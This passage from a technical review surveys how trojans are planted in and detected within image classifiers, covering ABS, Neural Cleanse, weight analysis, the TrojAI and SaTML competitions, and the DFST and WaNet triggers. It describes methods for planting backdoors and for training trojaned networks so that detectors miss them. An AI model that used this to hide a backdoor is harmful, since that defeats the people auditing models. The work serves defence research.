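The second family of triggers is photo filters, which the programme called "instagram" triggers. Reese and colleagues treat a filter as the colour condition extended from a polygon to the entire image. They say that filters "challenge the localization assumption made by many trigger inversion and detection methods", which usually look for a compact patch that drastically changes the answer. TrojAI also had localised filters, which recolour only part of the image.

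### ABS and its two searches

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a method published just before the programme began, had already dealt with both kinds of trigger. It used two Instagram filters as triggers, alongside patches and faint patterns. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and the Gotham filter makes it black and white with a bluish tinge.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) examines the network's neurons first and the pixels later. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if one trigger decides the answer on every image, training will probably leave the network with one or a few neurons dedicated to it. Forcing such a neuron to the right activation should then produce the target class even without the trigger.

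ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activation of every neuron. It then varies one neuron, holds the rest of its layer at the recorded values and tracks the score of each class. In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. When ABS raises it to about 70, the score for "car" rises from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network changes its answer.

Neurons for ordinary features can raise a class's score too, so ABS has to tell the two apart. For neuron n and class c, it computes

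lift(n, c) = min over x of [ max over v of Z_c(x, v) − Z_c(x) ]

Here x runs over clean images of other classes, v is the activation that ABS forces on the neuron, and Z_c is the score of class c. The formula takes the minimum because a universal trigger should work on every image, whereas an ordinary feature may raise the score on only some. ABS then ranks neurons by the gap between their highest and second-highest lift. A neuron that raises the scores of two classes about equally probably represents something they share, so it ranks lower.

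Because of the minimum, ABS can work with a single clean image per class. If the trojan responds on any image, the scan's starting point doesn't matter much.

A jump in the score is still not enough to identify a trojan neuron, because there may be no real image that can cause it. In one trojaned MNIST network, an ordinary neuron and a trojan neuron both produced a jump when ABS stimulated them. But the ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on any image, which was too low to cause the jump, while the trigger drove the trojan neuron to 10.4. ABS therefore takes the top ten candidate neurons and, for each one, tries to construct an input change that activates it.

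For patches, ABS searches for a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The search rewards a high activation in the chosen neuron and penalises changes to other neurons in the same layer. It also penalises the mask's size, much more heavily above a set limit, which was 6% of the image in most experiments.

For filters, it drops the mask and looks for a rule that transforms the whole picture. The rule is a single layer of weights applied to the original image and three versions of it, in which each pixel takes the highest, lowest and average value nearby, respectively. The search also rewards similarity to the original, to preserve what the picture shows.

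This second search is easier than the size of the trigger suggests. A filter changes all 1,024 pixels of a small traffic sign image, but it applies the same rule to each one. If one layer, shared by every pixel, turns 12 colour values (three for each of the four versions) into three new ones, it has only 36 weights. A mask and pattern for the same image have 4,096 values. The search is easy only if such a layer can closely approximate the real filter, and Liu and colleagues say their method cannot handle more complex transformations.

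The researchers tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks and measured how often the reconstructed trigger forced the target class. On the 170 trojaned networks they trained themselves, success rates averaged at least 90% for every combination of network type and trigger, including filters. Rates on clean networks were usually much lower, but the highest reached 80%, including on two of the 20 clean networks of one type. The "triggers" that ABS constructed for such networks resembled deer antlers.

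Neural Cleanse did far worse on the filters. Even with the full training set, it detected between 17% and 33% of the filter trojans, compared with 60% to 78% of the patches and faint patterns in the same networks. The published comparison between the methods uses different measures, scoring ABS by the average success rate of the triggers it reconstructed and Neural Cleanse by the share of networks in which it named the target class. Neural Cleanse's drop from patches to filters is better evidence because both results use the same measure.

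Trigger size can affect ABS if the limit on the mask is too small, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to trigger size. With the limit at 6%, a trigger covering 10% of the image still gave a success rate of 100%, but one covering 14% gave 33%. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the success rate never fell below 85%, even for triggers that covered a quarter of the image.

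A more basic weakness of ABS is its assumption that one neuron is enough to set off the trojan. Liu and colleagues trained trojans whose activity was spread more evenly across neurons, and ABS still found them, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. ABS did less well on source-specific trojans. In a network with ten of them, one for each class, it recovered nine, but in a clean network it also found a change that made the network classify every test image of one class as a deer. A change that has to work on only one class is much easier to find by accident.

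Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks that other people had published online. One estimates age from a photograph, and a small patch made it classify the people in 88.1% of 1,000 test pictures as 25 to 32 years old. They didn't know whether an attacker had planted the weakness, so they could only call the network suspicious, or at least faulty.

### Trigger inversion in the image rounds

Researchers, most of them at Purdue, developed ABS and adapted it for TrojAI's first four rounds. The teams then worked on problems already seen with white-square triggers, especially long scan times and the number of false candidates.

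The shortcut that speeds up Neural Cleanse can discard the real target too soon. In one TrojAI network, the trigger for the target class was still larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. Purdue's K-Arm keeps returning to all the classes. It chooses which one to work on next partly at random and partly by how small its candidate trigger is and how fast that trigger is shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, and slightly raised accuracy.

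SRI's TopoTrigger made the localisation assumption stricter. It penalises candidate triggers that split into separate pieces, so the search favours one connected shape. The search runs several times and rewards candidates that differ from those already found. A small neural network then assesses the candidates by their shape, colour and how reliably they change the tested network's answer. SRI trained it on networks labelled clean or trojaned, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

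The table gives the AUC that Reese and colleagues report for three teams' inversion methods on image classifiers. A dash means they list no inversion result for that team.

| Round | Networks in hidden test set | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
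| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

With so few networks in each test, a difference of two or three hundredths may be chance, but the gap between Indiana and the other two is too large and too consistent for chance to explain. Teams that used the same general approach on the same networks produced detectors ranging from good to not much better than guessing, so the details of the search matter a lot. Indiana's cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, nearly nine times the score for always answering 0.5, which means its detector often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

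Purdue and SRI kept adjusting their detectors to each new round, so their steady scores don't show that they had solved the problem by 2021. Many old submissions did poorly when NIST ran them on networks from other rounds. SRI's detectors for February 2021 did well on that round but failed to generalise to the two before it. Purdue's generalised better, with good results on August 2020 and reasonable ones on December 2020.

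In 2022 the programme moved on to object detectors, networks that find and label several things in one picture. A scanner for these has to search over which object an attacker might target, what it could be turned into and where the trigger could go. Methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per network, but NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It chooses a few likely pairs of classes in advance, and its search can return only polygon triggers.

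The Purdue team justified this restriction by pointing out that someone can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily apply a filter to a whole street. The assumption fitted the test, where ODSCAN's average accuracy over 594 networks was 0.94, against 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. Those figures don't show how well ODSCAN would detect a trigger that is not a polygon.

### Looking for trojans in the weights

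Weight analysis can treat a polygon and a sepia filter alike because it uses statistics of a network's weights, which involve no images. A defender computes these statistics for networks known to be clean or trojaned, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. ICSI's version used simple figures such as each layer's smallest, largest and average weight, as well as singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

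*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a trace that a trojan can leave in the last layer. Each class has its own row of weights there, and in most common designs these weights multiply activations that are never negative. A trojaned network has to choose the target class for any image that carries the trigger, whatever else the image shows, so training tends to give that class's row an unusual amount of positive weight.

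A defender can add up each row and check the largest sum with Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier. Q is the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour, divided by the range of all the values. If five classes have row sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12, then Q = (12 − 4) / (12 − 2) = 0.8, and the last class stands out. The calculation does not depend on the trigger's size.

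The method worked on TrojAI's polygon and filter networks. The paper presents it as the first to detect filters with such high accuracy, although ABS had already detected two filters in 2019. However, the argument about the last layer applies to universal trojans. If a trigger works on only one class of sign, it does not have to move every kind of image into the target class, so that class's weights may look normal.

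Whole networks are also hard to compare because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Reese and colleagues describe a simple linear classifier that sorts each layer's weights before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on MNIST networks from another trojan-detection contest, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers trained on German traffic signs.

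On TrojAI's networks from September 2022, sorting the weights instead lowered the AUC, from between 0.96 and 1.00 to between 0.80 and 0.94 for three types of network. This is probably because in later rounds the test team often inserted trojans into networks that were already trained. Such networks keep their neurons in the same order, and the extra training changes their weights only a little. An AUC near 1.00 may therefore be due as much to how NIST made the networks as to the trojans in them.

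Weight analysis also needs reference networks that resemble the suspect one. For small networks that classify pictures of clothing, 20 reference networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the method still worked when the test triggers differed from those in the reference networks. A company that downloads one large network may have no similar networks to compare it with, and would need to train many, with and without trojans, to create a reference set.

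Large networks are a further problem because they have more weights than their task requires, so many tiny changes can add up to a trojan without any of them standing out. For one fixed dataset and trigger type, ICSI's detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. On the object detectors from February 2023, ICSI's method reached an AUC of 0.75, while Purdue's inversion method reached 0.93.

### Filters turned out easier to catch than polygons

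Results from the September 2022 round suggest that detectors miss polygons more often than filters, the opposite of what we would expect if localisation were the main difficulty. Reese and colleagues examined the 96 best-performing submissions, which came from six teams and had an average AUC of 0.92. These detectors were more than 20% less accurate on trojaned networks without a filter trigger. The analysts concluded that changing the whole image is a less effective way to avoid detection than making a subtle local change.

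The localised filters recolour pixels much as the other filters do, but only in one region, and they were harder to detect, as polygons were. So in this round, triggers seem to have been hard to detect because they covered a small area. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the mask norm in Neural Cleanse.

That doesn't mean filters are easier to reconstruct, because the analysts treated the detectors as black boxes and did not separate weight analysis from inversion. There is no reason to expect weight analysis to work better on small triggers, and it did very well on this round. SRI's inversion method had an AUC of 0.86, its lowest on any of the image classification rounds, but that result isn't broken down by trigger type either.

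The teams also had 288 networks from the same round to learn from, which let their detectors adapt to the types of trigger in use. A defender facing an unknown attacker can't do this. The poor transfer between earlier rounds suggests that it helped. Peraton's run-time method, which compares the network's output on each incoming image with its usual range, also became more accurate when the team assumed in advance that the trigger was a filter and not a polygon.

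The analysis of the February 2021 round covers 14 submissions from Purdue and SRI and gives no separate results for polygons and filters, so the evidence that filters were easier comes from a single round of 216 networks. Many of the 96 submissions were successive versions of the same team's detector, so they aren't 96 independent results.

The number of classes also mattered. In September 2022, accuracy was 76% on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on those with more. This fits the expectation of Wang and colleagues that a trojan stands out better among many classes. But what makes a trojan hard to detect depends partly on the detector. In February 2021, Purdue's detector was weaker on networks with few classes, while SRI's was weaker on those with many.

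### What inversion still assumes

A search can find a trigger only if the network's output shows when a candidate is getting closer. TrojAI researchers noticed that slightly altering an image that carries the trigger often changes a trojaned network's output only a little. A nearly correct candidate therefore works nearly as well as the real trigger, and small improvements lead the search towards it. The researchers showed that an attacker can train a network to respond more abruptly, which removes this guidance and defeats detectors that depend on it, while the trojan still works.

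More generally, Reese and colleagues note that inversion assumes a trigger is consistent and small in feature space, as measured by its effect on the network's internal activations. A sepia filter can meet this condition although it alters every pixel, because the network may represent "sepia" with a few neurons. ABS assumes an extreme case, in which one neuron is enough. Reese and colleagues warn that complex or adaptive triggers may not be small even in feature space, and that inversion can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger looks just like ordinary data.

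## Twelve trojans of three kinds in one image classifier

TrojAI scored detectors on whether they flagged a trojaned network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, instead studied how well people can recognise a reconstructed trigger. They planted patch, style and natural-feature trojans in a single network, used nine tools to produce pictures of each trigger, and asked people what the pictures resembled.

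The researchers planted the trojans to test interpretability tools, which are meant to show people what a network has learned. The output of such a tool is usually hard to check because nobody knows what the network has really learned. When researchers plant a trojan, they know what the tool should find.

Casper and colleagues gave every tool the target class of each trojan, and the source class if it had one. A real defender wouldn't have this information. They also didn't compare trojaned networks with clean ones, so their results don't show how well the tools would detect whether a network has a trojan.

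### How the researchers planted the trojans

The network was a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues trained it for two more passes over a poisoned version of the data. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, a larger drop than a single trojan usually causes.

The four patch triggers were small pictures of a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each was 64 × 64 pixels and covered about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. The researchers pasted the patch at a random position in each image, varied its colours and added noise. They also blurred its edges so that the network could not rely on detecting a sharp border.

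The researchers made the style triggers by using style transfer to give photographs the look of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. They poisoned one image in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan.

The natural triggers were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The researchers used an existing object detector to find photographs with these objects in them, and changed only the labels. For example, they relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each trigger, twice the rate for the other trojans.

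Two of the patches and two of the styles were source-specific. The green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other pictures. All four natural triggers were universal.

The patches produced the target class in 92% to 98% of test images and the styles in 82% to 100%. The natural triggers worked in only 31% to 43%. A likely reason is that a fork in an ordinary photograph may be small, half hidden or seen from an odd angle, whereas a pasted patch is always in full view.

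### Nine ways to draw a trigger

The tools differ mainly in the kinds of images they can produce. TABOR normally favours a compact trigger, but for the style trojans, Casper and colleagues gave it a uniform mask over the whole image and relaxed its penalties.

Feature visualisation builds an image from scratch that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The researchers used four versions, combining two choices of neuron with two ways of building the image. The neuron was either the target class's output neuron or one of ten in the layer before it. They chose those ten by doubling the activation of each neuron in that layer and measuring how much the target class's score rose. The image was either a sum of waves (the Fourier version) or the output of a small network that turns pixel positions into colours (the CPPN version). The image fills the whole frame, so the method isn't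 limited to patches.

An adversarial patch is a square of pixels that makes the classifier output the target class when pasted into many different photographs. The search for a patch tries it in random positions and under random distortions, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but they come from an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. In one version, RFLA-Perturb, the search adjusts the generator's internal activations instead of the patch's pixels, so the patch tends to look like an object or a part of one. Casper and colleagues introduced a second version, RFLA-Gen, which retrains the generator itself so that it can produce many different patches quickly.

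They also introduced SNAFUE, which looks for real photographs that act like a synthetic patch:

1. It makes ten patches with RFLA-Perturb.
2. It runs these patches and 265,457 small natural images through the suspect network and records the activations in a late layer.
3. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
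4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 test photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

SNAFUE can only return images from its collection. Even when the researchers added the four real patch triggers to the collection, the final ten images included the right trigger in only two of the four cases.

It also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. Pasting pictures of cats onto envelopes made a standard ResNet-18 classify the envelopes as cartons. Such weaknesses were much harder to find between unrelated classes. When Casper and colleagues tried to get items of clothing classified as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the test photographs.

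### What people recognised

For each trojan, every tool made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best in the tool's own search. They then ran ten surveys. Nine showed the pictures from one tool each, and the tenth showed the pictures from all nine tools. Each survey had 100 participants, and nobody took more than one. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

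The last two columns of the table show the share of people who chose correctly, first with all the pictures and then with the pictures from whichever tool did best on that trojan.

| Trigger | Works on | Target class | Attack success rate | Recognised, all tools | Recognised, best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% | 70% | 97% |
| Clownfish (patch) | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% | 73% | 93% |
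| Green star (patch) | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% | 55% | 73% |
| Strawberry (patch) | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% | 35% | 69% |
| Jaguar (style) | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% | 12% | 35% |
| Elephant skin (style) | Any image | Ice cream | 100% | 4% | 43% |
| Jellybeans (style) | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% | 7% | 45% |
| Wood grain (style) | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% | 7% | 26% |
| Fork (natural) | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% | 88% | 98% |
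| Apple (natural) | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% | 94% | 97% |
| Sandwich (natural) | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% | 96% | 100% |
| Donut (natural) | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% | 45% | 86% |

With all the pictures, people recognised an average of 58% of the patches, 8% of the styles and 81% of the natural features. The natural triggers were the easiest to name even though their trojans were the weakest. A trojan that works reliably can still have a trigger that is hard to reconstruct. The elephant skin trigger worked on every test image, yet only 4% of people identified it.

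The next table gives the average for each tool and kind of trigger.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, output neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
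| Feature visualisation, CPPN, output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Showing all the pictures gave the best overall result, but its lead of two percentage points over RFLA-Perturb is too small to mean much. The standard error of a score for one tool and one trojan is up to five points. Extra pictures could also mislead people. For example, 69% recognised the strawberry from RFLA-Gen's pictures alone, but only 35% did when those pictures were shown with the other tools' pictures.

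Visualising inner neurons worked no better than visualising the output neuron, and worse with the CPPN version. Casper and colleagues think a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so pictures of single neurons show distracting features. If they are right, this is a problem for detectors such as ABS that rely on single neurons.

The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well the two match. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any tool, while people reached 47% with the best one. Automating the test with CLIP would therefore have underestimated the better tools.

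### Why the styles were so hard to recognise

Part of the difficulty comes from how the tools search. Adversarial patches, both versions of RFLA, and SNAFUE all look for something to paste into one region. A patch cannot change the texture of a whole photograph, so these searches cannot find the real trigger. They might still find a fragment of jellybean texture that partly activates the trojan, but people seldom recognised one.

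However, the four versions of feature visualisation had no such restriction, and their average on styles was 12%, the same as guessing. Searching the whole image is evidently not enough. The trigger is only one of many things the network has learned about its target class, so a search that maximises the score for "vizsla" can produce a picture of a dog instead of the trigger.

This would also explain why people scored below chance on the combined pictures. A hundred people answering four style questions at random would rarely score as low as 8%. The pictures probably resembled some of the wrong options more than the right one.

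TABOR had the highest average on styles, at 27%, including 45% for jellybeans. Casper and colleagues advise against treating this as evidence for widening the mask, because TABOR's pictures for the styles looked essentially like random noise. Participants had to choose an option, and the researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct one more than the others.

Weak multiple-choice results are generally hard to interpret. When 97% of people choose the smiley emoji, the picture must show something like a smiley, but a score of 30% might reflect a vague resemblance or a coincidence of colours.

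### Why the natural features were so easy

How easily people recognised natural features depended on the tool. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE averaged between 71% and 80% on them, while TABOR and the Fourier visualisations averaged 11% or less. The successful tools can only return real photographs or pictures from a generator that has learned what objects look like, which helps when the trigger is an object such as a sandwich. TABOR and the Fourier visualisations can produce almost any arrangement of pixels, and most arrangements that fool a network are meaningless to people.

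The survey may have made natural features easier too, because the answer options were words for natural features but pictures for patches and styles. A person who sees a blurry row of prongs can choose the word "fork" without matching its colour or shape to a particular image. The other options in that question were car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler, none of which looks much like a fork.

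The donut question was harder because all the wrong answers were also baked goods, such as muffins and croissants. Only 45% of people answered it correctly with the combined pictures. But the wrong answers for the sandwich were also foods, including pizza and omelette, and 96% still chose the sandwich. Easy options may therefore have raised some scores, but they can't explain all of the tools' success.

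The natural triggers were also all universal, while two of the patches were source-specific. With the combined pictures, people recognised the two universal patches 72% of the time and the two source-specific ones 45% of the time. On average across the nine separate surveys, they recognised universal patches 43% of the time, source-specific patches 24% and natural features 40%. A fair comparison uses only universal triggers, and it shows little difference between patches and natural features.

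Styles were still harder to recognize than patches and natural features. The two universal styles scored 8% with the combined pictures, no better than the source-specific ones. Exact rankings mean little with only four triggers of each kind in one network, but for every patch and natural feature, at least one tool brought recognition to 69% or more, while no tool got above 45% for any style.

### Saliency maps when the trigger is already in view

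The nine tools had to work without an example of a trigger. Saliency tools, also called feature attribution tools, have an easier task. They take an image and mark the pixels that most influenced the network's output. If the image contains the trigger, a good saliency tool should mark it.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 such tools on 100 images with patch triggers, using the ResNet50 and another classifier, VGG19. They measured the correlation, over all pixels, between each map and a true map that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A perfect match has a correlation of 1, and an unrelated map has a correlation of around 0.

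As a baseline, Casper and colleagues used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture and ignores the network, so its map would be the same whether or not the network had a trojan. Most of the saliency tools did little or no better than the edge detector. Five beat it modestly on average, and only one, occlusion, beat it consistently.

Occlusion directly tests whether a region of an image matters by covering one region at a time and measuring how much the network's output changes. The run-time defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, which paints over regions, relies on the same effect. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

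Februus also relies on a heat map, but its success is compatible with these poor results because the two experiments measure different things. Februus needs only the hottest part of the map to overlap with the sticker, and it can remove a large area around that part. A correlation over all pixels also falls when the map misses parts of the patch or highlights pixels elsewhere. A saliency map could therefore be useful for removing a sticker even if it shows the sticker's outline inaccurately.

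Other researchers have also used trojans to check saliency tools. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) includes blended patterns of varying visibility, which extends such tests beyond patches.

### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to beat their best score of 49%, achieved with all nine tools together. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve trojans, and the organisers showed them to 100 people in the same kind of survey.

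*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four main entries. Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

RFLA-Gen2 retrains an image generator to draw patches that make the network predict the target class, and penalises patches that look like that class. It also compares the trojaned network with a clean one, because planting a trojan can make a network confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger. Confusions that occur only in the trojaned network are clues to what the trigger is.

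FEUD starts with a patch search that penalises resemblance to the target class. A captioning program then describes the patch, and an image generator redraws it from that description. The redrawn pictures were the most realistic in the competition, but a picture can look realistic even when the search has missed the trigger. The captions that Moore and Shriver published with their code mention the clownfish, green star, fork and donut triggers, but the caption for the jellybean style describes a dog in a basket with a cake.

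All four style captions were wrong, and some seem to describe the target class or its surroundings. The caption for the jaguar style, whose target is a breed of dog, describes a dog standing in grass. The caption for the wood grain style, whose target is a monkey, describes birds on a tree branch. By default, FEUD searches for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, which suits the four patch triggers exactly but can't represent a style.

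Prototype Generation optimises a whole image instead of a patch, with few restrictions on how the image looks. It also rewards variety, so that a set of images shows different features of the target class. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximising only the class's score tended to produce images in which the class's stronger features obscured the trojans. They changed the objective to reduce this problem, but it did not disappear.

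### Searching with words instead of pixels

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) tests how strongly a network associates a class with any word a person chooses, and it does not generate images.

The method uses CLIP, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a photograph of a carrot and the word "carrot" have similar representations. Nicolson and colleagues run ordinary images through both CLIP and the suspect network and learn a linear conversion, h, from CLIP's representation to the network's late activations. For a concept c, such as "carrot", the converted text representation is

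v_c = h(CLIP(c))

This gives a direction in the network's activations that should correspond to carrots. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S(c, k) = ∇z_k · v_c

where z_k is the score of class k and ∇z_k shows how that score changes with each activation. In the last layer, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so ∇z_k is simply the class's row of weights. Once h is available, the test needs no images at all.

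Suppose a network has two activations and "carrot" corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the weights for "drum" are (1, 2), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. In a clean network with weights of (1, −0.5), the sensitivity would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The difference of 2.0 makes "carrot" suspicious. "Drumstick", with the direction (1, 0), would score 1 in both networks, so it would be removed from the list because the difference is 0.

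For the competition, Nicolson used a language model to compile a list of words related to the ImageNet classes. The method then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean ImageNet network was. Without this comparison, the top words would mostly describe what the class normally looks like. For example, in an ordinary ResNet50, the top concepts for "bullfrog" were other frogs, toads and turtles.

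Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on chest X-rays. They trained one classifier on normal data and another on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences most strongly linked to a collapsed lung, 13 mentioned such devices for the first classifier and 44 for the second. Because some of these sentences appeared even for the normal classifier, comparing the two lists gives clearer evidence than looking at one alone. The experiment shows that the method can also find accidental associations, which a user could mistake for a trojan.

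Like weight analysis, this comparison requires a suitable reference network. Clean networks are easy to obtain for the competition's standard architecture and dataset. TextCAVs also tests only the words a user supplies, so it will miss a trigger that isn't on the list unless a related word reveals it.

### Four secret triggers

The network contained four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Five teams tried to identify them, each with one guess per trojan.

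| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | Teams that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

This was a harder test than the survey because the teams had no list of answers to choose from. Their success suggests that natural features are easy to recognise with good tools, and that the earlier scores were not just a result of giving people words to choose from. The teams did know that the triggers were natural features, which narrowed the search considerably. As with the original trojans, a high attack success rate did not make a trigger easier to identify. Of the four triggers, the chair had the lowest success rate and was found by four teams, while the potted plant had the highest and was found by three.

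Only Yun's team and Nicolson identified all four. Both compared the network with a clean one, but their methods otherwise had little in common. The reported descriptions of the other methods do not mention such a comparison. With so few teams this could be a coincidence, but the wrong guesses show why the comparison would help. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, guessed "barrel" for the trojan that led to "drum" and "boxing gloves" for the one that led to "punching bag". Both guesses fit the target class, so the search probably found ordinary associations instead of the trojan.

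### The styles after the competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues concluded that people can discover patch and natural-feature trojans with current tools, but that "style trojans remain elusive". The competition makes it less likely that searching for patches is the only reason, because Prototype Generation produces whole images and TextCAVs doesn't depend on position or size. In principle, a user could give TextCAVs the words "wood grain" and measure the network's response.

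The organisers suggest that current tools may be unable to represent a style in a form that people understand, or that these styles may be too hard for survey participants to recognise in any reconstruction. It's unclear from the survey which is right, because participants never saw a perfect reconstruction. A control group that saw photographs with the real jellybean style applied would have shown how high a score was possible.

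Two later lines of work are relevant to the problem but don't solve it. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses an image generator guided by the suspect network to produce candidate triggers, without strong assumptions about what a trigger looks like. On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of trojan tests, this method was up to 7.1% more accurate at telling trojaned networks from clean ones. That figure doesn't measure how well it recovers triggers that people can recognise.

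The other line of work tries to remove trojans without first finding the trigger. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted four patch trojans and four natural-feature trojans in a ResNet50, following the earlier method but leaving out the style trojans. They then retrained the network on clean images while disturbing its internal activations in whatever way most increased its errors. They reasoned that such a disturbance might activate part of a trojan even if nobody knew its trigger, and that training could then weaken the trojan.

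They compared disturbing the activations with ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the pixels. Both methods trade accuracy on clean images against accuracy on triggered ones, so the researchers measured the improvement across the whole range of trade-offs. For patches, disturbing the activations gave a 68% greater improvement than disturbing the pixels. For natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. It may be smaller because a fork activates features the network also needs for ordinary photographs, which would make it harder to weaken the trojan without affecting normal recognition.

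## Style transfer and image warping: searching a network's internal features

People in the survey by Casper and colleagues could rarely recognise a style trigger. A detector has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether a network contains a trojan. But trigger inversion usually searches for one mask and one pattern that work on every image, and some triggers have no such mask or pattern.

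### Two triggers without fixed pixels

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, used the look of a sunset as a trigger. They trained an image generator on 250 sunset photographs to redraw any picture as if it had been taken at sunset. The attacker keeps the generator secret and passes an image through it to activate the trojan. The trojan, called DFST, worked in nine classifiers of small photographs, traffic signs, faces and ImageNet pictures, with attack success rates between 85% and 99.9%.

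WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's trigger, warps images slightly and smoothly. It had a success rate of at least 98.8% on each of the four datasets they tried. When they used a phone to photograph 50 warped images on a screen, the network still gave the target class for 96% of them.

Neither trigger fits the formula that Neural Cleanse uses, x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ, which calculates each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place. Warping also uses the neighbouring pixels. Suppose a warp shifts one spot by half a pixel, so that its new value is the average of the old pixel and the one beside it. If their brightnesses are 40 and 200, the new value is 120. In another photograph, where both are 40, the value stays at 40. The formula gives the same result for both photographs because the old pixel is 40 in each, so no choice of m and Δ fits both.

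Style transfer fits the formula even less well, because a pixel's new value can depend on a large part of the picture. The filter search in ABS doesn't cover warps either, because it applies one rule to every pixel and a warp moves different parts of the image in different directions.

### Networks that learned something simpler

The form of the trigger did not by itself protect these trojans from detection. When Nguyen and Tran planted their warping trojans by ordinary poisoning, Neural Cleanse flagged the networks. For the target class "airplane", it recovered a few scattered points, far smaller than the patterns it recovered for a clean network. The network had learned small pixel artefacts that the warp leaves behind, and Neural Cleanse could reproduce those with a mask and pattern.

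Nguyen and Tran then added training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicted the target class. After this, Neural Cleanse gave every network an anomaly index below its threshold of 2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trojaned networks scored lower than the clean ones, and the pattern for "airplane" was again large and shaped like an airplane.

Cheng and colleagues found the same thing. After ordinary poisoning with sunset pictures, a purplish tint was enough to activate the trojan. ABS can reconstruct a tint, and it flagged five of the nine networks. After the researchers trained the networks further to ignore such simple features, ABS flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse also missed all nine, with anomaly indices from 1.31 to 1.92.

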